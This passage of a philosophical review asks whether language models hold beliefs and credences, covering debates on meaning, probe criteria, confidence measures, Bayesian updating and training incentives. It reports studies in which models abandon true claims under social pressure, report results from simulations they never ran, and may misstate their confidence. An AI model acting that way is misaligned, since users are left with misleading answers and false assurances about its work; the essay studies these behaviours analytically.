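Herrmann and Levinstein's point about goals and means applies here, and Shanahan anticipates part of it. He grants that training may produce unexpected mechanisms inside the network but denies that they could be sensitive to truth. That denial seems too strong. Bob has probably never been to Burundi and depends on maps that other people checked. A model trained on what those people wrote could also depend on their checking. Shanahan can still reply that Bob could go and look if he had to. The disagreement is then more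 about what a believer must be able to do besides track the truth than about what the network tracks.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan clarifies that he never meant to claim that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs. He was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. His example is someone who walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full and reports back. The word fits better as developers add images, then web searches and the ability to run code, and finally a body in a real or virtual world.

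Many chatbots can now search the web and examine photographs. Such a system could look up the bridge in the town's archive, find the date 1934 and correct itself. By Shanahan's reasoning, that would make it more natural to say that the system had believed the date was 1931, but the same network without its tools would remain a poor candidate for having beliefs. This makes probe results harder to interpret, because a probe reads only the network, and Shanahan regards the whole system as the better candidate.

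### Whether the outputs mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the more radical argument that a language model's outputs have no meaning, because words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning and models lack such intentions.

They support the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees an animal, but the object is a cricket bat. Everyone around her would take her to mean the cricket bat, yet what she said seems false. Her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. She need not be conscious of that intention or able to put it into words. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, led her to speak.

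To support the second premise, they point out that the network works on numbers that stand for tokens, and that the same type of network can process amino acids or brain scans. Nothing in the network indicates that its numbers stand for words. They argue that if a model has implicit beliefs at all, these are about statistical relations between tokens. On this view, any belief that a model formed from web pages that mostly give 1931 would be a true one about which tokens go together, rather than a false one about the bridge.

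Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs seem to make sense by comparing them with a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail as if someone had written it. We read chatbots' outputs the same way, and we often learn something, because we choose the reading that fits our question.

Mandelkern and Linzen respond that a speaker can borrow meaning from a community. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats the claim. Even if she knows nothing else about Peano, she has said something false about him, since it was Gödel who proved it. A model that learned the name from human writing could refer to Peano in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also requires an intention to use it for the same person. If Lucy heard the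 name and gave it to her pet aardvark, she would not be referring to the mathematician when she used it for her pet.

Other philosophers hold that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. On this view, a model that uses "and" according to the rules of logic means "and" by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same network as one trained on English, so they conclude that the network cannot be sensitive to meaning.

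That last argument shows that the network alone does not determine what its states are about. But those who think meaning depends on history already accept this, and can say that the two identical networks have states about different things because different communities wrote the texts. The argument about processing is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the network encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the thing you swing. This is true of the first step, but later layers revise the encoding using the surrounding words, so "the bat flew out of the cave" and "she swung the bat" can lead to different internal states. It is still an open question whether such states amount to concepts.

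Having beliefs also doesn't require meaningful speech. A raccoon has no language but may still have a false belief about a bin. Similarly, a model whose sentences meant nothing could have a false belief if its internal states were about things such as bridges and dates. Only the second half of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, about what those states can represent, counts against this possibility.

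### How much can a believer get wrong?

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion raises a difficulty because it counts a state as a belief only when the state is mostly accurate. A model can then have some false beliefs, but by definition it cannot be wrong about everything, whatever the evidence shows.

The criterion comes from Donald Davidson, who argued that an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is right about most things. Someone learning an unknown language starts with remarks about the weather, because she can check it and expects the speaker to get it right. Once she has worked out the words, she can discover that he has strange views about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise require accuracy only on suitable questions, so a model could be wrong about a whole subject and still have beliefs about it.

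If we dropped the accuracy criterion and kept the other three, some absurd candidates would still fail. For example, a state that marks every true sentence as false and every false one as true would violate coherence. It would mark "Paris is in France" as false but "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" as true, so it would accept the combination while rejecting one of its parts.

A state that tracks what is true in Tolkien's novels is harder to exclude as a belief. It could be coherent, work equally well for the geography and the history of Middle-earth, and guide the output whenever the model continued a story. Without the accuracy criterion, we might have to say that the model believes hobbits exist. We could require the state to guide the output outside fiction too, but choosing situations this way would indirectly bring back the accuracy criterion.

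Another test is whether the state is reasonable given the model's evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this test for ordinary models because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. They make a possible exception for models trained on specially written data. If developers trained a model only on documents from an invented world, it might have reasonable beliefs that were almost all false. But a state that only recorded the documents' contents would also pass this test. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the model good evidence against the documents. A belief about the world should then change, but a record of the documents should not.

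For ordinary models, an easier solution is to require accuracy only when finding the state. Researchers would train a probe on undisputed facts, then apply it unchanged to the claim in question. If the probe classified "the bridge opened in 1931" as true, the model might have a false belief. This method still excludes the Tolkien state, which would fail on the undisputed facts, but it allows any number of errors on other claims.

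The solution relies heavily on uniformity, and the evidence for uniformity is mixed. It also can't show whether an apparent error is the model's or the probe's. If the probe agrees with the facts on 960 out of 1,000 settled claims, either the model or the probe could be wrong in each of the other 40 cases. To find out which, researchers would have to alter the state and see how the model's answers change. If they changed it from 1931 to 1934, the age the model gives for the bridge in 1951 should fall from 20 years to 17.

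The criterion of use needs a similar adjustment. Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to do better, in general, when its false beliefs become true. A false but useful belief is an exception, because correcting it makes the model do worse at something. Accepting only states whose correction improves performance would therefore exclude false but useful beliefs. Researchers should check whether the output changes as expected from the belief's content, and measure separately whether the change helps.

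### When a model gives way

People hold some beliefs so firmly that a clever argument against one only makes them suspect the argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for similar commitments in language models. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, not just one held with confidence. They chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the last as the least central.

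The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. Each conversation opened with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model without offering any evidence about the claim itself. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text cannot really know anything, turned the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. A model capitulated if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth, or presented its answer as hypothetical. The researchers ran five fresh conversations for each model and claim, and counted the model as having capitulated on that claim if it did so in any of the five.

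Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all eight older models give way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and pointed out the manipulation, but eventually gave way to arguments about their knowledge or their style of reasoning. Typically a model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then conceded the claim itself on that basis. Sokol and colleagues expected a model with a core belief to admit that it couldn't answer the argument and keep the claim anyway, but no model did this.

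Sokol and colleagues conclude that these five claims did not function as core beliefs under this kind of pressure, but they don't report how often models gave way. They also count suspending judgement together with endorsing a falsehood, although suspending judgement is a much smaller change. They did not put less central claims through the same conversations, so we can't tell whether the chosen five were more resistant than others. They did not test people either. The paper gives two accounts of the procedure, one in which a conversation stopped when the model first gave way and one in which it always ran for 20 turns, so it is hard to interpret how quickly the models gave way.

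Abandoning a claim under pressure doesn't show that a model never believed it. People readily give up the belief that a friend lives in Germany when someone tells them she has moved. The models, oddly, abandoned their claims without receiving any relevant evidence. If belief requires responding to reasons, as Pritchard thinks, this counts against the models having beliefs, though bad philosophical arguments sometimes persuade people too.

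It is also unclear what changed. In a fresh conversation, the same model again starts by affirming that the Earth is round, so the trained model may have a stable belief that a particular conversation can override. Or it may only have accepted the flat Earth for the sake of the conversation. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to do this, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. In one conversation, GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world in which the sun crosses the sky like a lamp, which would fit either a changed belief or fiction.

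A follow-up task could help to separate these possibilities. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, someone could ask it, in the same conversation, to estimate the flying time from Sydney to Santiago. The usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at the centre, makes this route far longer than it really is. If the model still gives a realistic time, it has probably changed only what it asserts. Similarly, a model that drops the date 1931 for the bridge as soon as a user objects may have changed its mind or may just be agreeing. Its next calculation of the bridge's age would be better evidence of whether it had changed its mind than its apology would.

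## What a model's uncertainty is and whether it is a degree of belief

A model that says a bridge opened in 1931, but drops the date as soon as a user objects, may never have been sure of it. If its credence, or degree of belief, in that date was only 0.4, it didn't believe the claim, however firmly it answered. Researchers can attach several numbers to a model's confidence, but it isn't obvious that any of them is a credence.

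### Words, facts and chance

A language model's probabilities are about which words come next, and there are many ways to word the same answer. Suppose a model receives the question "When did the bridge open?" and divides its probability among complete answers as follows, with invented numbers:

| Year given | Year alone | "In ..." | "It opened in ..." | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
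| 1934 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Any other year | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The most probable single text is "1934" on its own, with a probability of 0.21. But the model is more likely to give 1931 than 1934, because the three wordings of 1931 have a total probability of 0.40.

Length causes a similar problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. If an answer has six tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, even though every token was very likely. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which for six tokens is to take the sixth root, giving 0.9 again.

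A model can also be nearly certain which words come next without being nearly certain that they are true. If a leaflet has already given the bridge's date as 1931 three times, a model continuing the leaflet will give 1931 a very high probability the fourth time, regardless of what it represents about the bridge.

Researchers call uncertainty about facts aleatoric when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. Before someone tosses a fair coin, 0.5 is the right credence in heads, and reading more about coins won't improve it. The bridge opened on a definite date, so a credence of 0.4 in 1931 reflects only a lack of knowledge, which checking the archive could fix. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count ambiguity in a question as aleatoric. If the town had two road bridges, one from 1931 and one from 1934, a model that knew both dates might still give each date half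 the time.

A false credence can concern either kind of uncertainty. The patient who overestimates her chance of recovery is wrong about that chance even if she recovers. In the bridge example, checking the records shows which date is false.

### Three outward measures

Keeling and Street sort the common ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups, all of which use the model's output rather than the activations inside the network.

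One measure is the answer probability, which isn't shown in the chat. A researcher gives the model the text "The bridge opened in 1931. True or false?" and records the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token. If it is 0.75, the researcher takes the model to be 75% confident that the statement is true.

Another measure is agreement across repeated samples. The researcher asks the question in, say, 100 separate conversations and counts the answers. If 40 of them give 1931, the estimate is 0.4. A program that compared the answers letter by letter would treat "1931" and "It opened in 1931" as a disagreement, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between meanings. The procedure has three steps:

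1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
3. Work out the share pᵢ of answers in each group and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same and rises as they spread out.

Suppose ten samples give 1931 four times, 1934 three times and three other years once each. The entropy is about 1.42. If all ten gave 1931 in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy would be 0, but treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities.

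The third measure is stated confidence. The researcher asks the model how sure it is, and the model outputs a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This is the only one of the three measures an ordinary user is likely to see.

The measures often disagree. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral on causal judgements, logical fallacies and probability puzzles. The models strongly tended to overstate their confidence, and token probabilities only partly explained the confidence scores they reported. The paper concludes that these models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a person can also have a settled opinion and report it badly.

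### How temperature changes agreement

Agreement between samples depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The score xₖ that the network gives each token k, called a logit, can be positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The lower the temperature, the larger the differences between scores become.

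To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each year as a single token and suppose that the model considers only five years. It gives 1931 a score of 1.39, 1934 a score of 1.10, and the other three years 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so 1931 gets 0.4. At other temperatures the same scores give different results:

| Temperature | 1931 | 1934 | Each other year | Semantic entropy |
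|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | almost 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 32% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 1.42 |
| 2 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1.56 |

A researcher who sampled at a temperature of 0.1 would get the answer 1931 about 95 times in 100 and might conclude that the model was 95% sure. Another who sampled at a temperature of 2 would put the figure at 30%. The model's weights, which presumably encode whatever credence it has, are the same in both cases.

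The sampling method can have the same effect. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to pass a total probability of p. If p is 0.35, the probability of 1931 alone passes the threshold, so every sample gives 1931.

Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by sampling at a temperature of 1 and using top-p sampling with p = 1, which keeps every token. A temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because developers typically use it in training. With these settings, the answers follow the distribution that the model learned. But that distribution is over texts, so if people who write about the bridge disagree about the date, the samples may reproduce their disagreement rather than any doubt the model has.

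### Do the measures track credences?

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally. Such statements look like descriptions of the model, and researchers support them with measurements, which suggests they think there is something to measure.

Keeling and Street reject the two obvious non-literal readings of researchers' statements about models' confidence. The first is that the statements are shorthand for predictions about the next token. They reject this because researchers say that models are confident about who directed a film, not just about which word follows another. The second is that the statements describe numbers that researchers can usefully extract, whatever produces them. They reject this because many of these researchers want to build honest models and worry about models that only imitate a calibrated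 person, a worry that makes sense only if a model might have some confidence of its own.

*BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, is one exception to this description. It uses "beliefs" to mean the probability estimates that researchers elicit from a model. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions. Which sense a study uses still matters, because a false "belief" in the *BASIL* sense may be only an inaccurate estimate.

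Keeling and Street next ask whether models have credences at all. They take a credence to be a real mental state that combines with the agent's desires to cause its behaviour, whereas an economist may treat credences as a convenient way to summarise someone's choices. They think a computer could have such a state if what makes something a credence is what it does, not what it is made of.

Keeling and Street's case for credences in models is an inference to the best explanation. A model can find its way around a simulated space using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might sensitivity to statistical patterns in language. They give little weight to a model's own reports of confidence, because it learned to produce human-sounding text. Probes show that a model's internal states carry information about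 truth, but this doesn't make those states beliefs. If a model tended to want true things to be true, a probe could predict truth from the model's desires. A state that separates true from false also may not come in degrees. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in models are plausible but unproven.

Even if models have credences, the three measures may not track them. A model's stated confidence is sampled from a probability distribution, so a single report may not match the underlying credence. Collecting many reports would help, but the method would then depend on agreement between samples. That agreement varies with temperature and sampling method. Even after correcting for these, Keeling and Street find no account of how a credence would be reflected in the spread of answers.

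Answer probability raises the problem of getting from tokens to claims. Suppose the question is "Did the bridge open in 1931?" and the model gives "Yes" 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.10, all ways of disagreeing 0.20, "probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words 0.08. Keeling and Street consider three rules for finding the credence:

- The simple rule takes the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. But "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same thing, and the rule ignores them.
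- The additive rule counts every way of agreeing and gives 0.60. But stray words such as "triangle" take some of the probability, so the credences in "yes" and "no" won't add up to 1.
- The normalised rule divides agreement by agreement plus disagreement, 0.60 by 0.80, and gives 0.75. But it throws away "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim.

Nobody knows how to combine a 12% probability of "probably" with the rest. The probabilities also change when a researcher rewords the question.

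These arguments show that no outward measure can equal a credence, but they are less convincing as evidence that such measures carry no information about one. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still carries information about the temperature, and a model that gives 95% in 97 conversations out of 100 is not answering at random. We need a way to check whether a measure behaves as a credence would.

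### Does confidence follow the evidence?

One such check is whether the confidence changes correctly when new evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two claims after the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if one claim is true than if the other is. Suppose a model gives odds of 4 to 3 that the bridge opened in 1931 rather than 1934. It then reads a 1933 newspaper that mentions people crossing by ferry, and it treats such a report as six times as likely if the bridge opened in 1934 as if it opened in 1931. The odds should become 4 to 18, so its credence in 1931, leaving other years aside, should fall from 0.57 to 0.18.

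Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this using the token probabilities of pretrained models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, they compared the probabilities that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen before and after the speaker says that they prefer reading social observers. They calculated how far the odds should move from the probability each model gave that remark for each author. The correlation between expected and actual changes rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen model, but every model moved too little. On a logarithmic scale, the largest Qwen model moved about 48% as far as it should have. If the ferry report moved the odds by the same fraction of the correct amount, the credence in 1931 would fall only to about 0.36.

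Imran and colleagues doubt that token probability is a good proxy for credence, and their results don't remove the doubt. A model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to a person naming Austen if that person likes social observers. The model's probabilities would follow Bayes' rule fairly well even if it had no view about any author or reader.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) used all three outward measures with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Helpful evidence raised confidence on every measure, as it should. Irrelevant passages should not change confidence, but on science questions they lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.925 to 0.861. The measures also responded differently to passages that based the right answer on guesswork or vague memory. Token probability and agreement rose slightly, but stated confidence did not change significantly.

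The effect of misleading evidence is harder to interpret. On mathematics problems, misleading passages raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model may still have updated as a reader who trusted the passage would, because a model that adopts the passage's wrong answer will report its confidence in that new answer. To test the update properly, researchers would have to ask for the model's confidence in its original answer both before and after it sees the passage.

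In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave updated probabilities close to those implied by their earlier answers, though with significant deviations. But close agreement can be easy to achieve. In one of the paper's studies, 99% of GPT-4o's answers implied that the evidence was impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives the other hypothesis a probability of 100%, whatever probability the model gave it before, as long as that was above zero.

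Another test needs no outside evidence. A coherent believer can't expect her credence to rise. If it is 0.4 today and tomorrow's news has a 40% chance of raising it to 0.7, the news must otherwise lower it to 0.2, so that the average stays at 0.4. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that this is a necessary condition of Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and reports that Falck and colleagues found models violating it in 2024.

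Newer models give much more accurate probabilities when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the full description of an invented world with eight classes of protein, including the odds of every experimental result. The models' probabilities soon strayed far from the correct ones without reasoning, but were almost exactly right with it. In a harder version that needed a simulation, the models identified this need but reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as an ideal Bayesian.

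These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule, but applying it to numbers on the page doesn't require believing them. A student can work out the probability that a dragon is green without believing in dragons. Filbry and colleagues' results on consistency are better evidence of whether models have credences. They asked models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics, and checked whether a bookmaker could exploit the answers. For example, someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes that can't both happen will pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that together return at most $1. When the researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers were exploitable in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of error. When they asked about the events in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini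 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

Filbry and colleagues take this to mean that separate conversations do not share a lasting representation. A model may therefore form coherent credences within one conversation without carrying them into the next. That fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's probability depended heavily on the reasoning just before it.

Models that update well can also differ internally in ways their behaviour doesn't show. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that watch a user choose flights, infer what the user cares about, and recommend the next flight. They compared two copies of the same model, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on users' actual choices. The first matched the assistant's best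 recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. Transferring internal states from the first copy to the second improved the second, though not to the level of the first, so something belief-like apparently contributed to the recommendations. But Tsvilodub and colleagues stress that different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation, so correct behaviour doesn't establish what the model's credence is.

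### Does stated confidence explain decisions?

A credence should also guide what its holder does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose the patient or defer. They then checked whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision.

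If the probability a model states is its degree of belief, its diagnosis shouldn't reveal anything about the patient that the probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of having a condition but diagnoses it only in the first group, and the first group turns out to have it more often. The model evidently had information that its 30% did not express. Yamin and colleagues found some hidden information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Knowing the diagnosis improved predictions of who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by roughly 5 or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.

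The decisions should also shift consistently as the stated probability rises. They clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly shifted in the wrong direction in only one. For the stronger models, stated probabilities are a decent but incomplete guide to what drives decisions.

Passing both tests would not show that a model states its credence accurately. A model could inflate its figures by a fixed rule, stating 95% when its credence is 40% and 99% when it is 60%. It would still pass, because its figures would put the patients in the right order and leave out no information. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting. To detect this inflation, researchers would need to fix the stakes, as Smolin and Wilder did. If a model states 95% but doesn't act when the stakes justify acting at any credence above 50%, it is either ignoring the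 stakes or overstating its credence.

Keeling and Street observed in 2024 that researchers were not basing claims about credences on consistent choices. Yamin and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder have since supplied evidence of this kind. It makes it more plausible that models have credences, at least for some models and tasks, but it doesn't make any single outward sign a reliable measure of those credences.

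### Four combinations of credence and stated confidence

Since credence and stated confidence can differ, a false claim such as "the bridge opened in 1931" can come with four combinations of the two:

| | High stated confidence | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High credence** | Candidate false belief: the model represents 1931 as the date and states 95% | Hedged error: the model represents 1931 as the date but states 40% |
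| **Low credence** | Bluff: the model represents the date as doubtful but states 95% | Admitted guess: the model represents the date as doubtful and states 40% |

The top left cell contains only candidates for false but useful beliefs, because ordinary mistakes that help nobody would fall there too. "Bluff" doesn't imply an intention to deceive. That cell also includes a guess with a stock figure attached and a model playing an overconfident tour guide. A hedged error might occur if training had taught a model to sound modest about everything. It could still be a false but useful belief, since the benefit might come from what the model does rather than how sure it sounds.

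The boundary between high and low is conventional, and a model with a credence of 0.55 doesn't fit well in either row. The more serious difficulty is that we can read the column from the model's answer but have to infer the row.

### Errors that never vary

Repeated sampling is good at exposing guesses. With the scores used above and a temperature of 1, ten samples would all give the same year only about once in 9,000 tries, so a researcher would almost certainly see conflicting answers. At a temperature of 0.1, all ten would agree more than half the time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to one factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. This interpretation is reasonable if the question is clear and the temperature isn't too high.

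Sampling can't detect a falsehood that the model gives every time, because it only measures variation. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in answers to trivia and science questions. They counted a model's most likely answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

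Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true and reading the probability it gave to "True" worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, scoring between 0.53 and 0.75.

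Not all self-consistent errors belong in the high-credence row. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which increases agreement between samples. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2, all 15 samples at that temperature will match the more likely answer about 40% of the time. A model might also repeat a popular myth because people usually write it, while representing it internally as false.

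Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Most of these errors are therefore not falsehoods that every model learns from the web, though the Llama model is much larger and may have learned more facts.

Another approach is to ask about related facts instead of repeating the question. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates how well structured a model's belief is from whether its answers to related questions are also correct. For a suspected false belief, the related answers should fit the falsehood. If a model dates a bridge to 1931 in all 15 samples but describes townspeople waiting for the ferry in 1932 because there was no bridge yet, it probably doesn't have a stable belief about the date, even though its answer is stable.

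## When training would reward a false credence and when only a bold answer

A model that gives the same wrong date for a bridge every time may be sure of the date, or it may have learned to answer firmly however unsure it is. The way developers score its answers in training affects which explanation is more likely. Common scoring schemes reward a model for answering boldly even when its credences are accurate, and a false credence usually adds no further reward.

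### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is more than 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so a model gets the highest expected score by answering above that threshold and abstaining below it.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 in its best guess, 1931, and its guesses at this credence are right 40% of the time. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold for answering is 0, and answering earns 0.4 points on average. If an error loses 3 points, the threshold is 0.75, and answering earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points. The same accurate credence therefore leads to a firm "1931" when there is no penalty and to "I don't know" when the penalty is 3 points.

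Most tests of language models penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues compare these tests to school exams. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains errors.

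Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (For 75% the paper prints 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar deductions. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because otherwise no single model, unless it is always right, can score best at every penalty. A larger penalty would favor a more cautious model.

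*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scheme in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so answering earns p − t on average. It also cautions that this incentive doesn't ensure the model knows its own chance of being right.

### Errors without false credences

Pretraining also produces wrong answers from accurate credences. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing two tasks, writing claims and judging them. Imagine a list of claims, half of them valid and half of them errors. Any language model can sort the list if we count a claim as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. In simplified form, they prove that

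share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of claims it misjudges − V/E − δ

V/E is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If people never appear in the training data, the model can sort their correct birthdays from wrong ones no better than chance, so it misjudges about half the claims. V/E is close to 0 because each person has 364 wrong birthdays. If δ is also close to 0, nearly every birthday the model gives for these people will be wrong.

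δ is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that the model gives a probability above the cutoff. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the two shares differed much, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

A calibrated model must therefore make errors, and these errors need not involve false credences. A model that gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365 represents its ignorance accurately, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

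### Biased action and biased belief

According to error management theory, natural selection should favour behaviour that avoids the more harmful of two kinds of mistake, even if the total number of mistakes rises. An animal that avoids anything that might be poisonous is an example.

Proponents of error management theory present it as an explanation of biased thinking, but McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argue that much of what the proponents describe is only biased action. McKay and Efferson note that two leading proponents, Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle, define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, which hides the difference between biased thinking and biased action. For example, a man might think a missed romance is so much worse than a rebuff that he will approach any woman with more than a 1% chance of being interested.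 If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and be rebuffed 98% of the time, even though his belief about their interest is accurate.

McKay and Efferson's model gives the same threshold as the exam. Let z be the loss from the worse mistake divided by the loss from the milder one. Leaving aside random variation in choices, a person should act to avoid the worse mistake once its probability exceeds 1/(1 + z). In the exam, withholding a right answer loses 1 point and giving a wrong one loses c, so z is 1/c and the threshold is again c/(1 + c). As z rises, the threshold falls fastest at first, from 0.5 when the losses are equal to 0.25 when one is three times the other, so even a modest difference in losses can make someone with accurate beliefs look very biased.

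McKay and Efferson also show that several changes in a person's thinking can produce the same behaviour. A man may think a woman is more likely to be interested, think a missed chance is worse, or feel surer that he is in a setting where rebuffs don't matter. Similarly, a model might answer "1931" because its credence in that year is inflated, because it gives little weight to errors, or because it takes the question for part of a test, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

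McKay and Efferson do leave room for useful false beliefs. Someone who hears an object approaching should be ready slightly before it arrives. Ideally, the listener would estimate the arrival time accurately and act early. But if something prevents accurate estimates, perhaps because the brain circuits for them would require too many resources, systematically early estimates would be better than systematically late ones. McKay and Efferson think error management theory needs such a constraint to explain why selection would distort beliefs rather than just adjust behaviour.

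Johnson et al. (2013), who defend the theory, respond to this challenge by trying to explain why humans would have needed biases. They also apply the theory to practical decisions, such as how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand. An engineer doesn't need a false belief to make that decision, since she can design for a much stronger earthquake than she expects. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people evolved an ability to bias their own belief and doubt. McKay and Efferson's question about the constraint applies to this ability too.

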